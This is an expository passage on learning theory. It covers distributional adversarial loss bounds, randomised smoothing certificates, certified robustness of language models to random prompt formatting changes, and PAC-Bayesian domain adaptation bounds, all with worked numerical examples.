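A guarantee is easier to prove when there are fewer possible noise distributions. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) assign k noise distributions to each input and define the loss on that input as the classifier's highest failure probability under any of them. With k = 1, this is the averaged loss. If each distribution always returns one fixed perturbation, it is the worst-case loss over k perturbations.

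The distributional adversarial loss is stricter than testing each kind of noise separately, because the worst distribution can differ from picture to picture. Suppose a classifier always fails on half the pictures under blur and on the other half under sensor noise, but makes no other errors. Its averaged loss is 50% under either kind of noise, while its distributional adversarial loss is 100%.

For a class of VC dimension V, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that every classifier's training loss is within ε of its expected loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training inputs is of order

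( V log(mk/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε².

Here m, the number of draws from each distribution for each input, must be at least of order log(1/ε)/ε². The proof works by counting the ways the class can label all the noisy inputs, as in the earlier bound for a finite number of perturbations, so k appears only inside a logarithm. A proper learner can therefore succeed by minimising the training loss.

If some classifier has zero loss, the number of inputs falls to order ( V log(mk/ε) + log(1/δ) + 1/ε ) / ε. This still includes a 1/ε² term, but that term no longer multiplies V.

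For ε = 0.05, m is about 1,200, ignoring constant factors. Increasing k from 3 to 300 then raises the number of training inputs by about 40% but multiplies the number of noisy pictures by 140.

The theory also covers infinite families of noise distributions. If every distribution in the family is within total variation distance ε′ of one of k representatives, training on the representatives adds at most ε′ to the error. If instead each distribution's density is at most the highest of the k representatives' densities at every point, its failure probability is at most the sum of theirs, so the error grows by at most a factor of k.

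In theory, this helps with the high-dimensional problem. For uniform noise on CIFAR-10 photographs with limits between 8/255 and 16/255, about 21,000 representatives are enough for every such distribution to be within a TV distance of 0.05 of at least one. Because k is inside the logarithm, this only about doubles the number of training pictures compared with a single distribution, but each picture would need about 25 million noisy versions.

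Ahmadi and colleagues apply their result to randomised smoothing by treating an attack as a shift in the centre of the Gaussian noise. If the shift has length a and the noise has standard deviation τ, TV is 2Φ(a/(2τ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. For a shift of half a standard deviation, a failure rate of 1% could rise to 20.7%. The inequality behind the smoothing certificates is much sharper here:

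p′ ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + a/τ ),

which gives 3.4%. Neither bound contains the dimension, but the permitted shift is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, it changes each value by less than 1% of τ.

### Random changes to prompts

Zhou and colleagues use a transfer lemma of this kind for random typos and formatting changes in the prompts of language models. The lemma compares the true distribution of perturbations with uniform noise in a box, a fixed range for each coordinate. Suppose that no perturbation inside the box is more than b times as likely as under uniform noise, and that at most a share s of perturbations fall outside it. Then

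(true failure probability) ≤ b · (failure probability under uniform noise) + s.

With b = 3 and s = 1%, a failure rate of 1% under uniform noise guarantees at most 4% under the true distribution.

A language model represents a prompt with thousands of numbers, so b would be enormous in that space. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by working at the model's last layer, which is linear. There, the margin between the correct answer and one rival answer depends on a single linear combination of those numbers, so the box becomes an interval and b can stay moderate.

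The bounded-density assumption is still a problem because typos and formats are discrete. A finite list of formats can change the margin by only finitely many amounts. Each amount has positive probability under the true distribution but zero probability under uniform noise, so b is infinite. The lemma applies only if we treat the list as a sample from a smoother distribution.

Their main certificate is also stricter than it needs to be. Let c be the largest change in the margin that any perturbation in the box can cause. A margin above c rules out every failure in the box. At the 10% failure rate allowed in the experiments, the theorem always requires a margin of at least 1.15c, so anything it certifies would also pass this simpler check.

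A version that uses the variance of the margin can certify more prompts when large changes are rare. The certified shares given earlier for Qwen-3-8B come from this version. Under the same formatting changes, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality certified no prompts before the researchers corrected for the average shift in the model's outputs, and 27.4% of them afterwards.

Zhou and colleagues tried a modest change of noise. They split 200 prompt formats at random, fitted the correction on half and tested it on others. Across tasks, it recovered an average of 93% of the accuracy that Qwen-3-8B had lost to formatting changes, 68% for Olmo-3-7B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, it recovered more than half of the loss on four of six tasks but made one task much worse. The correction also lowered average accuracy on unchanged prompts by 3% to 5%. All the formats came from the same pool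 and all the prompts from the same tasks, so these results do not show what would happen with a new kind of formatting or a new population of prompts.

### New inputs without labels

Domain adaptation means training a model on labelled data from one population, the source, for use in another, the target. In *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) consider binary classification with an unlabelled target sample.

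Their approach compares pairs of classifiers drawn independently from the posterior Q. Let d(Q) be the probability that the two disagree on a new input, and e(Q) the probability that both are wrong. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the average error is

L(Q) = d(Q)/2 + e(Q).

Writing S for the source and T for the target, and subtracting one version of this identity from the other, we get

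L_T(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + ½ |d_T(Q) − d_S(Q)| + |e_T(Q) − e_S(Q)|.

This is the bound in *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015). Its middle term measures the divergence between the two populations, which we can estimate without labels because it only requires checking whether two classifiers agree. The last term requires labels from both populations.

Suppose that pairs of classifiers disagree on 6% of source inputs and are both wrong on 2%, so the source error is 5%. On unlabelled target inputs they disagree 14% of the time, which adds four percentage points to the error. If both are still wrong on 2% of target inputs, the target error is 9%. But if the new hospital's scanner makes nearly all the classifiers misread the same scans, both could be wrong on 30%, and the error would be 37%. We can't tell these two cases apart from unlabelled scans, because the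 disagreement rate is 14% in both.

Older bounds measure the divergence between source and target by the largest change in disagreement for any pair of classifiers in the class. Germain and colleagues prove that the average change over Q is never larger. The 2015 bound also corrects an earlier PAC-Bayesian version that could remain loose even when the source and target were identical. A bound computed from samples also includes the usual penalty for the divergence KL(Q‖Q₀).

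*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) replaces the unknown joint error with a weighted version of the source's joint error. The weight depends on how much the populations differ, and a separate worst-case term covers target inputs that lie outside the source. In the simplest case, no labelled input is more than b times as likely in the target, and the identity gives

L_T(Q) ≤ d_T(Q)/2 + b·e_S(Q).

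In the example with b = 3, this is 7% + 6% = 13%, slightly better than the 15% from multiplying the whole source error by 3. The formula no longer contains the target labels, but b is a ratio for labelled inputs, so we still can't verify it from unlabelled data.

These papers bound ordinary classification error, and none of the work on probabilistic robustness discussed so far proves a PAC-Bayesian domain-adaptation bound for a robust loss. To extend the papers' bounds to the averaged loss, we only need to apply them to source and target inputs with noise added.

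The threshold loss first requires a single label for each classifier and input. This label is the class that the classifier returns on at least a share 1 − ρ of the input's perturbations, or "unstable" if no class reaches that share. When the tolerance ρ is below 1/2, the classifier fails the threshold exactly when this label differs from the correct one. If only one of two classifiers fails, their labels must differ, so the target's threshold loss is at most d_T(Q)/2 + e_T(Q), where the disagreement d_T and the joint error e_T are now defined by these labels. The density ratio then bounds e_T(Q) by b·e_S(Q) as before.

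We could estimate the new disagreement from unlabelled target pictures, although each picture would need many random perturbations. The joint error remains the obstacle. If a new scanner causes most networks to fail on the same noisy scans in the same way, their disagreement can stay low while their robustness falls sharply.
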